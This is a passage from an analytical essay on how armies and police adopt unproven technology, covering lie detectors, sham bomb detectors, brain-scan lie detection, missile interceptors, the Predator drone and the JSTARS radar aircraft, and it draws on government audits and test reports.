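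The best evidence of a benefit in the field comes from the device's later use in Afghanistan, where insider attacks had killed more than 140 coalition troops since 2007. Reis (2020), in *Counterintelligence in Afghanistan*, cites a count of over 30,000 PCASS examinations by Afghan intelligence units between December 2012 and June 2016. The examinations led to the removal of over 400 Afghans from positions close to coalition forces and the breakup of several infiltration cells. Reis, who spent seven months in Kabul observing and talking with NATO advisers and their Afghan counterparts, calls PCASS "an extraordinary deterrent tool".

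These figures show that the vetting programme had some effect, but not how much of it was due to the lie detector. Examiners also used equipment that copied contacts, messages and deleted files from people's phones. An insurgent commander's number in a recruit's phone is evidence whatever the lie detector's result. Coalition troops were also leaving, and Reis notes that less contact with Afghan forces would reduce casualties even without vetting.

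The 400 removals were little more than 1 percent of the 30,000 examinations. At Battelle's error rate, roughly 3,400 truthful people would have received a red light. Either the device performed differently in Afghanistan or later checks cleared most of the people it flagged. The units could have measured what PCASS contributed by giving some recruits only the interview and the phone search, then comparing the results.

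Even if the device deters people, the effect may not last. The press was already reporting its error rates in 2008, and an insurgent group could learn about them by sending recruits and seeing who got through. A group that knows how to get a green light has no reason to stay away. It may even prefer a base where guards trust the green light, because a recruit who passes will face fewer questions.

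### Detectors that detected nothing

Any use the ADE 651 had came from people's belief that it worked. A British company sold the device to Iraq as a bomb detector. It was a swivelling antenna on a plastic handle, with no battery. The seller claimed that the user's static electricity powered it and that special cards tuned it to explosives, drugs or other substances. In fact, small, unconscious hand movements made the antenna swing, as with a dowsing rod.

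Iraq spent about $85 million on the ADE 651, paying up to $60,000 for each device. By 2009, most police checkpoints in Baghdad had one, and officers normally used it in place of a physical search. A guard and a driver for the *New York Times* took two rifles and ammunition through nine checkpoints using the device, and nobody found them. In October 2009, bombers got about two tonnes of explosives into the centre of the city and killed 155 people. They must have passed at least one checkpoint of the kind that used the device.

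Thai agencies spent more than $20 million on over 800 units of a similar device, the GT200. Soldiers in the south of the country used it to look for bombs and to pick out people for searches and detention. In February 2010, the Thai government had it tested blind. Operators had to say which of four boxes held explosives, with no clues from anyone present. They were right in 4 of 20 rounds. Someone guessing would be right in 5 on average, and in 4 or more about three times in four. In the United States, Sandia National Laboratories had tested several devices of this kind and found none that beat chance.

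Users still had reasons to trust the devices. Jehad al-Jabiri, the Iraqi general in charge of bomb disposal, said he did not care whether the ADE 651 was magic or science as long as it found bombs. Thailand's army chief and his officers pointed to finds in the field, but these can easily happen by chance. Soldiers search where the antenna points, and in a district with many hidden weapons they sometimes find one. They remember it, but nobody counts the weapons they walked past. The ADE 651 also came with an excuse for failure: the operator was tired, tense or badly trained. Money played a part too, since al-Jabiri later went to prison for corruption.

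British courts convicted both sellers of fraud in 2013. James McCormick, who sold the ADE 651, got ten years in prison, and Gary Bolton, who sold the GT200, got seven. Iraqi police were still checking cars with the devices in July 2016, when a bomb killed about 300 people in Baghdad's Karrada district and the prime minister ordered the police to stop using them.

### When the readings have to be ignored

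The ADE 651 could have saved some lives, because a bomber who believed in it might have turned back. But for that, the police only had to hold it where drivers could see it. They could have ignored the antenna and searched as many cars as before. A dummy security camera deters thieves in the same way, and it does little harm because nobody relies on its pictures. The harm at the Baghdad checkpoints came from officers who let cars through because of the device's reading.

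The argument from belief therefore works only if drivers trust the device and the police do not, which is hard to arrange. If thousands of officers know that the device is a prop, the secret will get out. But if they don't know, they will act on its readings, and the harm will depend on how often it is wrong. So step 3 of the argument, which weighs the gains against the harm of wrong results, requires accuracy figures, contrary to the claim in step 4 that they are unnecessary.

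PCASS could be more useful than the ADE 651 because its readings carry some information, at least about untrained people in a laboratory. An interviewer can reasonably ask a few more questions after a red light, provided somebody then checks the answers by other means. The ADE 651 cannot serve even this limited purpose, because its antenna points at a car with a bomb no more often than at any other car. But PCASS may be harder to give up, because its users will have some real successes to cite and a single blind test with boxes cannot show how well it detects disloyalty.

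A security force can also deter bombers without deception. Police who announce that they will search one car in ten, chosen at random, give every bomber a reason to worry. The risk of being searched remains even when a bomber knows exactly how the system works, and the searches find some bombs.

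## Neural imaging and the gap between laboratory and field

The polygraph and PCASS record sweat, breathing and blood flow, which fear can change as easily as lying can. Around 2000, researchers began looking for signs of deception in the brain, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). In several experiments, researchers identified the lie in about nine volunteers in ten. US defence agencies paid for some of the work, and two companies, No Lie MRI and Cephos, started in 2006 to sell the scans. But nearly all the evidence comes from cooperative volunteers who lied because a researcher told them to.

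### What the scanner measures

When part of the brain becomes more active, more blood flows to it. Blood carrying oxygen has different magnetic properties from blood that has given it up, so a scanner that images the whole brain every few seconds can detect the change. Researchers infer brain activity from this measure of blood oxygen, and need a second inference to get from brain activity to a thought. *Emerging Neurotechnologies for Lie-Detection*, by Wolpe, Foster and Langleben, warned in 2005 that scientists did not fully understand how blood oxygen is related to brain activity.

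The signal shows only relative changes, so researchers have to compare two conditions. *Using Brain Imaging for Lie Detection* (Langleben and Moriarty, 2012) explains this method, called "cognitive subtraction", with coloured squares. If a volunteer looks at white squares and then black squares of the same size, the difference between the two sets of images should show how the brain processes the two colours. A deception experiment compares lies with truthful answers in the same way, but it isolates lying only if nothing else differs between the two.

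*Functional MRI Lie Detection* (Simpson, 2008) describes a typical experiment by Kozel and colleagues. Thirty volunteers each took either a ring or a watch in a mock theft. In the scanner, they read 80 questions and pressed a button to answer yes or no. The researchers told them to lie about the theft and answer everything else truthfully, and the volunteers expected an extra $50 if an observer could not tell when they were lying. On average, three regions towards the front of the brain were more active when they lied. A common explanation is that a liar has to hold back the true answer while making up a false one.

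A 2014 meta-analysis combined 23 fMRI studies of deception. Several regions, including parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex, were more active during lies in more studies than chance would explain. No region showed this pattern in all or nearly all of the studies.

Those regions also handle attention, memory and self-control. In one experiment, three volunteers each chose a number and then looked at a series of numbers without answering any questions. In all three, the chosen number produced extra activity in prefrontal and parietal areas. In another experiment, volunteers memorised a banknote and a playing card, and later saw them among other items. The memorised items produced extra activity in some of the areas that researchers had linked to lying, although nobody had lied. The scans may therefore show only that an item matters to the person, much as the checkpoint's axle gauge showed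 only that a truck was heavy.

### From a group average to one person

Even a real difference between groups may be little help in judging one person. Suppose a brain region's average activity is higher in liars than in truth-tellers by half the standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people vary. With 100 people in each group, researchers could be almost certain that the difference was real. But the groups would overlap so much that the best cut-off would sort only 60 percent of people correctly.

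If activity in both groups follows a bell curve of the same width, and the cut-off is halfway between the averages, then:

share of people sorted correctly = Φ(d ÷ 2)

Here d is the gap between the averages in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its middle. Wolpe and colleagues cite gaps of 1.1 to 2.09 for polygraph tests of concealed knowledge, which correspond to sorting about 70 to 85 percent of people correctly. Reaching 99 percent would require a gap of about 4.7. Scanning more volunteers makes researchers surer of the average difference, but it does not make the verdict on any one person more accurate, because the formula does not depend on the number of volunteers.

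Most of the early studies reported only group averages. *Law, Responsibility, and the Brain* pointed out in 2007 that such averages do not allow firm conclusions about individuals. A few researchers tried to classify individual people or answers.

| Experiment | People | What researchers tried to work out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock theft, first group | 30 | Ring or watch? | 28 right (93%) |
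| Mock theft, new group | 31 | Ring or watch? | 28 right (90%) |
| Hidden playing card | 22 | Which answers were lies? | About 90% of lies caught, 86% of truths cleared |
| Hidden number | 28 | Which of six numbers? | 24 right (86%) |

The second row is better evidence than the first because Kozel and colleagues chose the brain regions using the first group, then tested them on new people. The playing-card result is doubtful. Volunteers had to press one button much less often for truths than for lies, so the program may have partly learned to recognise a rare movement.

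The hidden-number experiment compared fMRI with the polygraph on the same 28 people. Each wrote down a number from 3 to 8 and denied having it. The majority vote of three polygraph examiners, each with at least 20 years' experience, identified the number for 20 of the 28. Three brain-imaging experts who were new to deception research did better after 15 minutes of training. The majority verdicts from the two methods agreed for 17 people and were right for all of them. This is promising, but 17 cases are too few to rule out a substantial error rate.

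However, everyone in the table's experiments was lying about something. The researchers only had to find the lie, whereas an interrogator needs to know whether there is one. A 2009 experiment did include innocent people. It tested only the 25 of 36 volunteers whose lies the researchers had already detected after an earlier mock theft, which should have made the task easier. Some of these volunteers then committed a mock act of sabotage. The scans flagged all the guilty volunteers, but also 67 percent of the innocent. At those rates, a positive scan multiplies the odds of guilt by only 1.5, compared with 5 for the polygraph in the National Research Council's example.

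### What changes in an interrogation room

A volunteer who lies on instruction is cooperating with the researcher, who knows that the lie is coming. The MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience's *fMRI and Lie Detection* (2016) reports that many researchers doubt whether this counts as lying. A detainee can decide at each question whether to lie and, when lying, is trying to deceive someone who does not know the answer.

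The people tested in the laboratory also differ from those who would be questioned in the field. The volunteers in the hidden-number experiment were healthy and averaged 24 years of age and 17 years of education. When Simpson reviewed the research in 2008, nobody had tested the method on juveniles, elderly people, or people with head injuries or addictions. In a later study, offenders with antisocial personality disorder lied on instruction while being scanned, and many did not show the usual prefrontal activity.

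Volunteers in these experiments stood to lose $20 or $50, while a detainee may face years in prison and may find the truth painful to tell. Simpson cites an argument that truthful defendants also hold things back, including anger at the accusation. If the scans detect the effort of holding back, they could mark these defendants as liars. Fear alone may be less of a problem for fMRI than for the polygraph, because fMRI does not rely on sweating or a racing heart.

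Practice also changes the signal. In one experiment, lies that volunteers had memorised produced less activity than spontaneous lies in nearly all the brain regions linked to deception. According to Simpson, the volunteers had rehearsed for only minutes, while an intelligence officer might spend weeks learning a false identity. Any of these differences could cause the kind of distribution shift that makes an AI system fail on unfamiliar data.

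The method also requires the subject's cooperation. The examiner has nothing to interpret if the subject refuses to enter the scanner or answer the questions, and head movement can ruin the images.

A subject can also seem to cooperate while beating the test. In *Lying in the Scanner* (2010), Ganis, Rosenfeld and colleagues detected deception in every participant who used no countermeasures. Accuracy fell to 33 percent when participants used a simple countermeasure, making imperceptible finger and toe movements linked to irrelevant items. The test relies on one item standing out, and the movements made other items stand out too. Three years earlier, *Law, Responsibility, and the Brain* had reported proponents' argument that brain imaging was less prone to countermeasures than the polygraph.

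In a 2010 fraud trial in Tennessee, the defendant offered brain scans by the company Cephos as evidence that he had not meant to break the law. One of the three sessions indicated deception, but Cephos discounted it because he was tired. The judge excluded the evidence, partly because nobody knew the method's error rate in real life. Tiredness may affect a scan, but if the examiner can decide afterwards which sessions count, an error rate measured in the laboratory no longer applies.

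### Brain fingerprinting and the agencies that declined it

Electroencephalography (EEG) is a cheaper and more portable way to study the brain. It records electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. Lawrence Farwell used EEG to develop "brain fingerprinting", a test of whether a person recognises something. According to *Historical Techniques of Lie Detection*, the test relies on a brain response called the P300, and Farwell later added other features of the signal.

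The brain's response appears about 300 to 500 milliseconds after a person sees or hears something new or significant. If a thief stole a red car, the examiner might mention a yellow car, a red car and a green car. A stronger response to the red one suggests the suspect knows about the theft. But it does not show how he knows, since a witness or anyone who had read about the theft in a newspaper might react the same way.

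A subject's failure to react may not mean much either. Farwell gave Terry Harrington a brain test 23 years after the crime for which an Iowa court had convicted him. Harrington did not respond to phrases such as "parked cars" and "weeds and grass", and Farwell concluded that he had no memory of the crime scene. The state objected that a lack of response to such general phrases, after so long, could not show that he was innocent. Harrington went free after a witness recanted, and Wolpe and colleagues report that the test played no part in the outcome. They also note that Farwell kept his method of analysis secret, so nobody else could validate it.

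Senator Charles Grassley asked GAO, Congress's auditor, to find out whether federal agencies had a use for the technique. *Investigative Techniques* (2001) reports that officials from the CIA, the Defense Department, the Secret Service and the FBI did not expect to use it. The examiner needs details that only the culprit and the investigators know, so the test can't help screen employees for unknown misconduct. The officials also thought the costs of research, equipment and training would exceed the benefits.

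Brain fingerprinting is a counterexample to the idea that security agencies will adopt any promising device. But the main reason GAO gives for agencies not adopting it is its "limited use", not a lack of validation. Seven years later, the Defense Department sent PCASS to Afghanistan on thin evidence. Unlike brain fingerprinting, PCASS offered a way to screen large numbers of people without knowing what any of them had done. In these two cases, which are too few to prove a rule, the need for a tool seems to have mattered more than the evidence for it.

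### Funded research and operational use

The Pentagon has supported research on brain scans and lying. According to Tennison and Moreno, its research agency, DARPA, funded pioneering experiments on the difference between lies and truths. In fiscal 2011, DARPA received about $240 million for cognitive neuroscience, and the Army, Navy and Air Force together received $113 million. Those sums covered the whole field, so they do not show how much went to lie detection. The US Army Research Office also helped pay for the hidden-number experiment, as did No Lie MRI, which had a commercial interest in the result.

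The National Research Council wrote a report on neuroscience for the Defense Intelligence Agency in 2008, with Moreno on the committee, and another for the Army in 2009. The 2008 report repeated the Council's finding that traditional lie detection was not accurate enough, and recommended research combining several kinds of measurement. It also cautioned that brain measurements, like polygraph measurements, do not directly reveal what a person is thinking or feeling. Tennison and Moreno cite the 2009 report for ideas about soldiers' own brains, such as using magnetic stimulation to combat fatigue. As they describe the two reports, neither records any agency using brain scans on detainees.

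The claim that interrogators used fMRI on suspected terrorists comes from Jonathan Marks, a bioethicist at Penn State University. Medical Xpress' *High-tech interrogations may promote abuse* (2008), a university press release, says there is evidence of this, but the only source it identifies is "previously unpublished statements of an experienced U.S. interrogator". It does not name the interrogator, an agency or a place. An experienced interrogator might well know, but outsiders cannot check the account, and it is much weaker evidence than the records of PCASS in Afghanistan.

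The ACLU, a US civil liberties group, shared this suspicion. In 2006, it requested records on brain scanning in interrogation from the Defense Department, the CIA, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security. It also noted that the two fMRI companies were marketing their services to several of these agencies. The marketing and the records request show that operational use was plausible, but not that it took place.

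Marks's warning about the consequences applies whether or not scans had already taken place. He argued that fMRI, which some commentators had suggested could make torture obsolete, might instead become a "license for further abuse", because a vivid image of a detainee's brain could convince interrogators that they had caught a terrorist. Recognition is also easy to misread. Marks had lived in London during the IRA's bombing campaign, and said his own brain would "light up" at the mention of Semtex, a plastic explosive.

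### Trials first, or a ban first?

Langleben and Moriarty think that the error rate is the most important missing fact and that small laboratory studies cannot determine it. They propose that government agencies jointly fund large trials at several centres, like those for new medical treatments. The trials would have to establish how accurate the scans are for an individual, and their predictive value in the population that examiners want to test. Independent funding matters because No Lie MRI based its service on a method from Langleben's own research group.

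A useful trial would include people with nothing to hide, vary what participants stand to gain or lose, and teach some participants countermeasures. Researchers would also have to fix the scoring rules in advance, so that nobody could discard an inconvenient session. But no ethics board would let them threaten volunteers with prison. They could scan real suspects who agreed to take part and wait for other evidence to settle the cases, but many cases would never be settled, as polygraph researchers have found.

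Some critics think existing results are enough to reject the method. Langleben and Moriarty cite one who argued that laboratory accuracy of 80 to 90 percent was too low for use in the field. That objection is right for mass screening, as it is with the polygraph, but 90 percent accuracy would be valuable to an investigator with two equally likely suspects, if the method achieved it in the field.

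Scientific American's *To Tell the Truth*, an opinion article from December 2010, called for a ban on all uses of the scans outside research until rigorous, independent tests had shown that they work. It noted that no government agency had found that they did. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer has argued that courts should not be so strict, because if judges exclude flawed science, juries will depend even more on their own judgement of who is lying, which may be worse. As with PCASS, someone first has to show that the scan does better than the judgement it would replace.

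A ban on using a technology is compatible with running trials of it. In 2009, Moriarty urged courts to adopt a moratorium, and three years later she and Langleben called for trials. France took a different approach in 2011, banning commercial brain imaging for such purposes but allowing experts to use it in court. According to Langleben and Moriarty, none of the neuroscientists consulted on the law had encouraged the court use.

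Scientists have remained cautious about using brain scans to detect lies. *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* (Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen, 2013) found that nearly all independent researchers who had published on the question thought fMRI was not ready for criminal courts. In September 2024, *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection* reported that there was still no proven method for assessing whether legal testimony is true, although private companies had continued to advertise scans.

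The case for banning brain scans until trials succeed is stronger for military interrogation than for courts. A judge can hear experts from both sides before a scan affects anyone, while a detainee may have no chance to challenge the result before his treatment gets worse. Interrogators would also lose little from a ban, since an unwilling detainee can spoil the scan by moving his head.

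## Why armed forces field technology early

A pressing need may explain why the Defense Department adopted PCASS but not brain fingerprinting. People have also attributed armies' use of unproven technology to the severe harm a missed attack can do, competition with rivals, secrecy, the interests of the people who run a programme, and long gaps between wars.

These explanations can be checked against three American systems: interceptors against long-range missiles, the Predator drone and the JSTARS radar aircraft. Official testers and auditors published a good deal about each.

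### Urgency and the cost of waiting

The argument from urgency is that testing takes months or years. If soldiers are in danger now and a new device would protect them, some who could have been saved will die before testing ends, even though nobody can identify which ones.

Armed forces sometimes have a real need to field technology early. In January 1991, two days before the planned start of the air war against Iraq, the US command in charge was "desperate for targeting information", according to *JSTARS plays critical role in Operation Desert Storm* (Tagg, 2015). The Army had no long-range system that could find targets by day and night in nearly all weather.

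Urgency justifies skipping a test only if the danger will arrive before the test could finish. Sometimes a politician sets the deadline, not the enemy. A war can also be a reason to test more carefully. Thomas Christie, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) at the time of the attacks of 11 September 2001, wrote in DOT&E's *Annual Report FY2001* (2002) that there might be no time to fix a weapon once troops had it. His office sped up, rather than skipped, the testing of systems that might help against terrorists.

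A related argument is that acting on weak evidence makes sense because a missed threat does more harm than a false alarm. That is a good reason for a guard to open a suspicious truck, but not for the army to buy a doubtful detector that may lead guards to search less.

In some jobs, such as warning of a nuclear attack, a false alarm is the greater danger because it could start a nuclear war. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, argues that the United States avoided catastrophe in the past by using conservative techniques in its nuclear command systems and keeping needlessly complex software out of critical functions. If she is right, armed forces do not always prefer the newest technology and can be cautious when the harm from an error is obvious enough.

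A simple rule covers both kinds of case. Let *p* be the chance that a device works well enough to be useful. Let *B* be the benefit it would bring, if it works, during the time a proper test would take. Let *H* be the harm it would do in that time if it does not work. On average, fielding the device now is better than waiting if:

p × B > (1 − p) × H

This is the same as requiring that *p* be greater than H ÷ (B + H).

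Suppose an army is considering two devices, and testing each would take a year. One is a scout drone that would replace some dangerous patrols. The other is a sensor that would replace hand searches at a checkpoint, so guards could stand farther from the trucks.

| | Scout drone | Sensor in place of searches |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it works | 30% | 80% |
| Lives saved in the year if it works | 10 | 2 |
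| Lives lost in the year if it does not | 1 | 40 |
| Expected result of fielding it now | 2.3 lives saved | 6.4 lives lost |
| Chance of working needed to justify it | 9% | 95% |

The army should use the drone, which will probably fail, but hold back the sensor, which will probably work, mainly because a failed sensor would do more harm. If the guards kept searching by hand and used the sensor only as an extra check, a bad sensor would do little harm, and a much lower chance of success would justify trying it.

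In an October 2001 briefing published by the Federation of American Scientists, a Pentagon official called drones "attritable", meaning that the military could accept losing some, especially if the alternative was losing an aircrew.

The rule is only as reliable as its inputs, which are guesses before a test. Someone who wants the device can easily supply an optimistic *p*. The rule also assumes that the test will go ahead after the device is in use. If early use delays the test, a bad device does harm for longer than the calculation assumes.

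### Fear of a rival

Competition is another argument for haste. A rival that fields a powerful weapon first may gain an advantage that is hard to reverse. The rival may not wait for its own tests, so a country that waits could fall behind.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, examined the consequences of this competition in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He accepts that the US military has strong reasons to seek technological superiority, including to deter attacks. But deterrence only affects people deciding whether to attack, so it does not prevent accidents. New military technologies are complex and hard to understand, and they interact in ways their designers did not plan. Danzig therefore expects accidents, unforeseen effects and sabotage.

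Other countries also tend to copy a new technology soon after it appears, and they may spend less on safety, so an American lead increases the number of dangerous systems in the world, including ones Americans do not control. Danzig concludes that on a number of occasions the US national security establishment "will lose control of what it creates". He thinks nobody can reliably estimate the risk, and that keeping "humans in the loop" offers little protection and will offer less over time.

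An article in Foreign Policy (2018) compares the risk from military AI to that from stock-trading programs, which have reacted to each other so quickly that they caused sudden crashes. Regulators can halt trading in a stock when its price moves too fast, but nobody can halt a battle that way.

Danzig wants the military to plan for accidents as seriously as for attacks, and to design systems that can recover from failure. He also wants the United States to work with its opponents on reporting systems, shared controls and plans for emergencies. He does not propose giving up the pursuit of superiority.

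There are good reasons to doubt that arms races explain much early fielding. An unreliable weapon gives its owner little advantage, so a country in a real race has reason to test its weapons well. Officials who want money for a programme also have an incentive to exaggerate how close a rival is. And strictly, a race requires two sides trying to field the same thing first, which was not the case in the three American examples. The interceptors were a response to other countries' missiles. Designers built JSTARS to find Soviet tank columns, and the Soviet threat was already fading when the aircraft first went to war.

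These replies weaken Danzig's own argument less, because it requires only that several militaries adopt complex technology, whether or not they are racing. His evidence from nuclear weapons, aviation and digital systems supports the claim that accidents follow new technology, but it is weaker support for the claim that competition causes them, since some would have happened without a rival.

### Secrecy, careers and long gaps between wars

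A secret programme has few outside reviewers, so its faults may go unnoticed, and people who could learn from its failures may never hear of them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Little Predator That Could* reports that the Pentagon acknowledged losing about 20 Predators but did not release exact details of every crash. Even official testers can be denied information. In 2001, the Air Force tested Hellfire missiles on the Predator and maintained that the work was only experimental. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, said the Air Force did not give it the results.

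However, DOT&E published that complaint. The US government also published harsh verdicts on all three systems discussed here, so secrecy cannot be the main reason they were fielded early. Secrecy may matter more in programmes that outsiders have never heard of, but outsiders cannot count the failures in those programmes.

One argument is that the officers, officials and companies promoting a programme gain when it moves into production and lose when a test delays it. They often have a say in how much testing takes place. DOT&E described an example in 2002. Each programme had to pay for its own tests and part of the upkeep of the test ranges, so managers saved money by testing less. With fewer tests to share the upkeep, the price of each test rose, which gave managers even more reason to cut testing.

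*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, also puts much of the responsibility on procurement officials and contractors. It argues that the way they developed the systems "set end-users up to fail".

Excellent systems have promoters too, though, so having promoters does not distinguish a bad programme from a good one. Officials may also have an interest in a decision without that interest changing what they decide.

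The last argument is that armies rarely use many of their weapons. A hospital can see every day whether its equipment works, but a missile may spend decades in storage without anyone firing it at an enemy. The Strategy Bridge's *Technological Optimism and the Imagined Future* gives the example of the Sparrow, an American air-to-air missile. Combat over Vietnam revealed problems with the missile and with how aircrews used it.

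Rare use can explain why nobody notices a bad weapon, but not why armed forces field it early. Even when a device is used often, people learn from using it only if they find out when it is wrong. Iraqi police used sham bomb detectors at checkpoints for years because nobody was counting the bombs the detectors missed.

### Interceptors fielded before a successful test

The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system (GMD) is meant to protect the United States against a small attack by long-range missiles. A rocket carries a "kill vehicle" into space, where it has to find an incoming warhead and collide with it.

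In September 2000, President Bill Clinton declined to deploy such a defence. He said he could not conclude that "we have enough confidence in the technology", according to a collection of quotations in Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight, Appendix 9* (2016). The Union is an American advocacy group and a long-standing critic of the system. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress seemed ready to cut the programme's funding significantly, according to Union of Concerned Scientists' *Catalyst Spring 2019* (2019). In 2002, President George W. Bush's administration announced that it would field the system by late 2004.

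To meet the date, the administration exempted the programme from the usual "fly before you buy" rules, which require a major system to pass realistic tests before deployment. GAO warned in 2003 that GMD depended on ten critical technologies and that the Missile Defense Agency had begun to combine them before they had matured. By December 2005, the agency had fielded 10 of the 20 planned interceptors. GAO reported that the agency could not verify how well the system performed because flight tests had fallen behind. It also found the performance of some interceptors questionable because the programme had neglected quality control. The agency later had to do an extensive retrofit, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

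The agency had fielded 30 interceptors by 2016. *Shielded from Oversight* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2016) reports that nearly all of them were installed before their design had hit a target in a test. The group's *May 2017 Missile Defense Test Was Not Held Under Real-World Conditions* reports that the system destroyed its target in 4 of 10 tests from 2004 to May 2017, and that the tests were easier than a real attack would be. Appendix 7 of *Shielded from Oversight* says that dozens of tests would be needed to know the system's reliability.

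According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon argued that missile defences can be tested realistically only once they are built and deployed. The argument has some merit, since testers cannot try out a whole network of radars, computers and silos until it exists. But they can fly a single interceptor against a single target much earlier, without first putting 30 interceptors in the ground.

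The decision is easier to defend under the expected-cost rule than critics suggest. An interceptor that works four times in ten might save a city, and one that misses leaves the country no worse off than having none, unless a president takes greater risks because he trusts it. But fielding it early helps only if an attack comes during the years that testing would have taken. A missile attack in those years was unlikely, and the attacks of 11 September did not make one more likely, since the attackers used airliners.

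The rush also slowed the programme down. GAO found that developing, producing and fielding the system all at once had come at the expense of its goals for cost, quantity and performance. The agency running the programme was more careful with an airborne laser and a different interceptor, which it was not yet fielding. This suggests that the deadline was the main cause of the rush, and that fear of failing to stop a missile made the deadline easier to defend.

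### A drone that failed its test and succeeded in war

The Predator is an unmanned aircraft that can circle over an area for 20 hours or more and send back video. It began in 1994 as a demonstration project. A US command judged it useful enough to justify building more, and the Air Force then flew the aircraft left over from the demonstration on real missions almost continuously.

The proper operational test did not take place until October 2000, in Nevada. By the time DOT&E reported on it, the Air Force had already bought all 12 planned systems, each with four aircraft and a ground station. Bad weather grounded the test system three times. Its errors in locating targets were about twice what the requirement allowed. The testers estimated that it could keep an aircraft over a target 400 nautical miles away 60 percent of the time, while the requirement was 75 percent. The infrared camera gave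 only a 5 percent chance of recognising a tank, compared with a goal of 90 percent.

The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, concluded that the Predator was "not operationally effective or suitable". The Air Force's own testers saw the same problems but called it effective "with limitations". Inside Defense's *Predator UAV Given Poor Review Pentagon Testers* reported that US forces were already using the drone against the Taliban in Afghanistan when news of the verdict came out. It soon became one of the most admired weapons of the campaign.

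The testers themselves explained why their findings differed from experience in the field. They had judged the Predator against the Air Force's stated requirements, which included flying in poor weather and finding targets precisely, while units in the field gave it easier jobs. Those units knew its limits and worked around them, for example by keeping it on the ground unless the weather was perfect, according to AccessWDUN. A drone that can watch a road on a clear day is valuable to a commander who has no other way to watch it, even if it fails most of its requirements.

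DOT&E noted that assessments between 1995 and 2000 had already identified many of the faults that appeared in the Nevada test, and that the developers had not corrected them. Because the workarounds made the drone useful despite its faults, there was less pressure to fix it.

### Two prototypes over Iraq

JSTARS (Joint Surveillance Target Attack Radar System) is a converted Boeing 707 with a long radar under its body that can detect distant vehicles moving on the ground. At the end of 1990, it existed only as two development aircraft, and the Air Force did not expect it to be ready for service until 1997. On 18 December, the order came to prepare both aircraft for war. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Joint STARS Does Its Stuff* (1991) describes the next three weeks, when technicians hurriedly installed equipment they had not planned to test until 1992 and 70 servicemen learned to run the consoles.

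The two JSTARS aircraft flew 54 missions, with at least one every night of the war. When Iraqi troops seized the Saudi border town of Khafji, JSTARS crews reported that no reinforcements were on the way, and allied commanders counterattacked at once. Both services rated the system's performance as excellent, according to GAO's *Tactical Intelligence* (1993), and Army officials called it the most valuable intelligence and targeting system of the campaign. But Pentagon analysts thought the studies of its wartime performance had significant limitations.

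The aircraft could not have flown without staff from Grumman, the main contractor, who made up four of the 18 people on every flight. The deployment also set back the system's testing and development at home. Aviation Week's *Less Disruptive* quotes General Fogleman calling the war "very disruptive" to both.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, many in Washington doubted that the Air Force would get the 20 production JSTARS aircraft it wanted. Afterwards, the Air Force expected to get them all. In early 1996, two JSTARS aircraft went to Bosnia, where a peacekeeping deployment replaced part of the planned operational test. GAO's *Tactical Intelligence* (1997) reports that the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) found the system had clearly met only 18 of 71 criteria. The system had been shown to be effective only for "operations other than war", and as tested it was "unsuitable".

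Even these results were flattering, because about 80 contractor staff had deployed to support the aircraft. The Air Force's test agency wrote that its test director had allowed them a bigger role than the law on operational testing permits. The Pentagon replied that they were there to support a real mission. That is a fair reason to send them, but the results are still not a good guide to how the system would perform without them.

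DOT&E sent its report to Congress on 20 September 1996, and the Pentagon approved full production of JSTARS five days later. GAO noted that the White House was promoting JSTARS to NATO during the same months, but did not show that this influenced the decision. The Army also hurried, ordering 18 of the ground stations that receive the radar data in the first year of limited production, although GAO said it needed only 4 for the operational test.

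Urgency therefore explains the 1991 flights well, but not the 1996 production decision. As GAO noted in 1997, the Pentagon could have kept buying a few aircraft at a time until tests had shown that the system was fit for combat. Promoters and budgets explain the production decision better, although the evidence is circumstantial.

### What separates good early use from bad

JSTARS in 1991 and the Predator in Afghanistan had two advantages over the interceptors. Commanders used them alongside other sources of information and did not have to give anything up. The crews also learned quickly about some kinds of error, such as when the radar showed a convoy but a pilot found an empty road. Interceptor crews get no such feedback in a year without attacks.

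This feedback was incomplete, however. Pilots could report that a convoy shown on radar was not there, but they were less likely to discover one that the radar had missed. They might also bomb the wrong convoy and never find out. JSTARS operators distinguished missile launchers from tank columns partly by how the vehicles were arranged on the ground, and a mistake in doing so could kill people without anyone recording it. Early use is much easier to defend when a device helps someone decide where to look than when it helps decide whom to attack.

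It also matters whether early use leads to a large purchase. An army that sends two prototypes to a war can bring them home if they fail. Buying 19 aircraft, or filling silos with 30 interceptors, commits it to a design for decades and makes any later fix expensive. In both the Predator and JSTARS programmes, success in the field made it easier to buy the system before it had passed its tests. But that success showed only that the system was useful in the jobs commanders had chosen for it, with help they might not have in a larger war.

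A commander who wants to use an unproven device could get most of the benefit by fielding a small number, keeping the old method in place, and having someone record failures as well as successes. The formal test should still happen on schedule. If it has to be delayed because the aircraft or engineers it needs are at the front, the decision to buy in quantity should be delayed too.

### Are armed forces worse than anyone else?

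Most of the proposed causes also apply outside armies. Police forces face emergencies, companies compete with rivals, and every large organisation has people whose careers depend on a project. Companies were selling brain scans as lie detectors before anyone had run a large trial. Regulators usually require trials before a company can sell a new drug, but surgeons can often adopt a new operation without them.

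Secrecy and rare use probably do affect armies more, but the US military has an unusual safeguard. In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which by its own account was meant to put "fly before you buy" into practice. A police department that wants a new device usually has no independent office to test it and report the result to the legislature.

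Ranking these institutions would require knowing what share of new devices each puts into use before testing them properly. Famous failures can't provide that figure, because people remember the scandals and forget the devices that worked or that somebody quietly turned down. When Christie became head of testing in 2001, Senator John Warner told him that the country did not need "another M-16 type problem", referring to a rifle that had jammed on soldiers in Vietnam more than 30 years earlier. Clinton's refusal to deploy missile defence in 2000 is much less well known.

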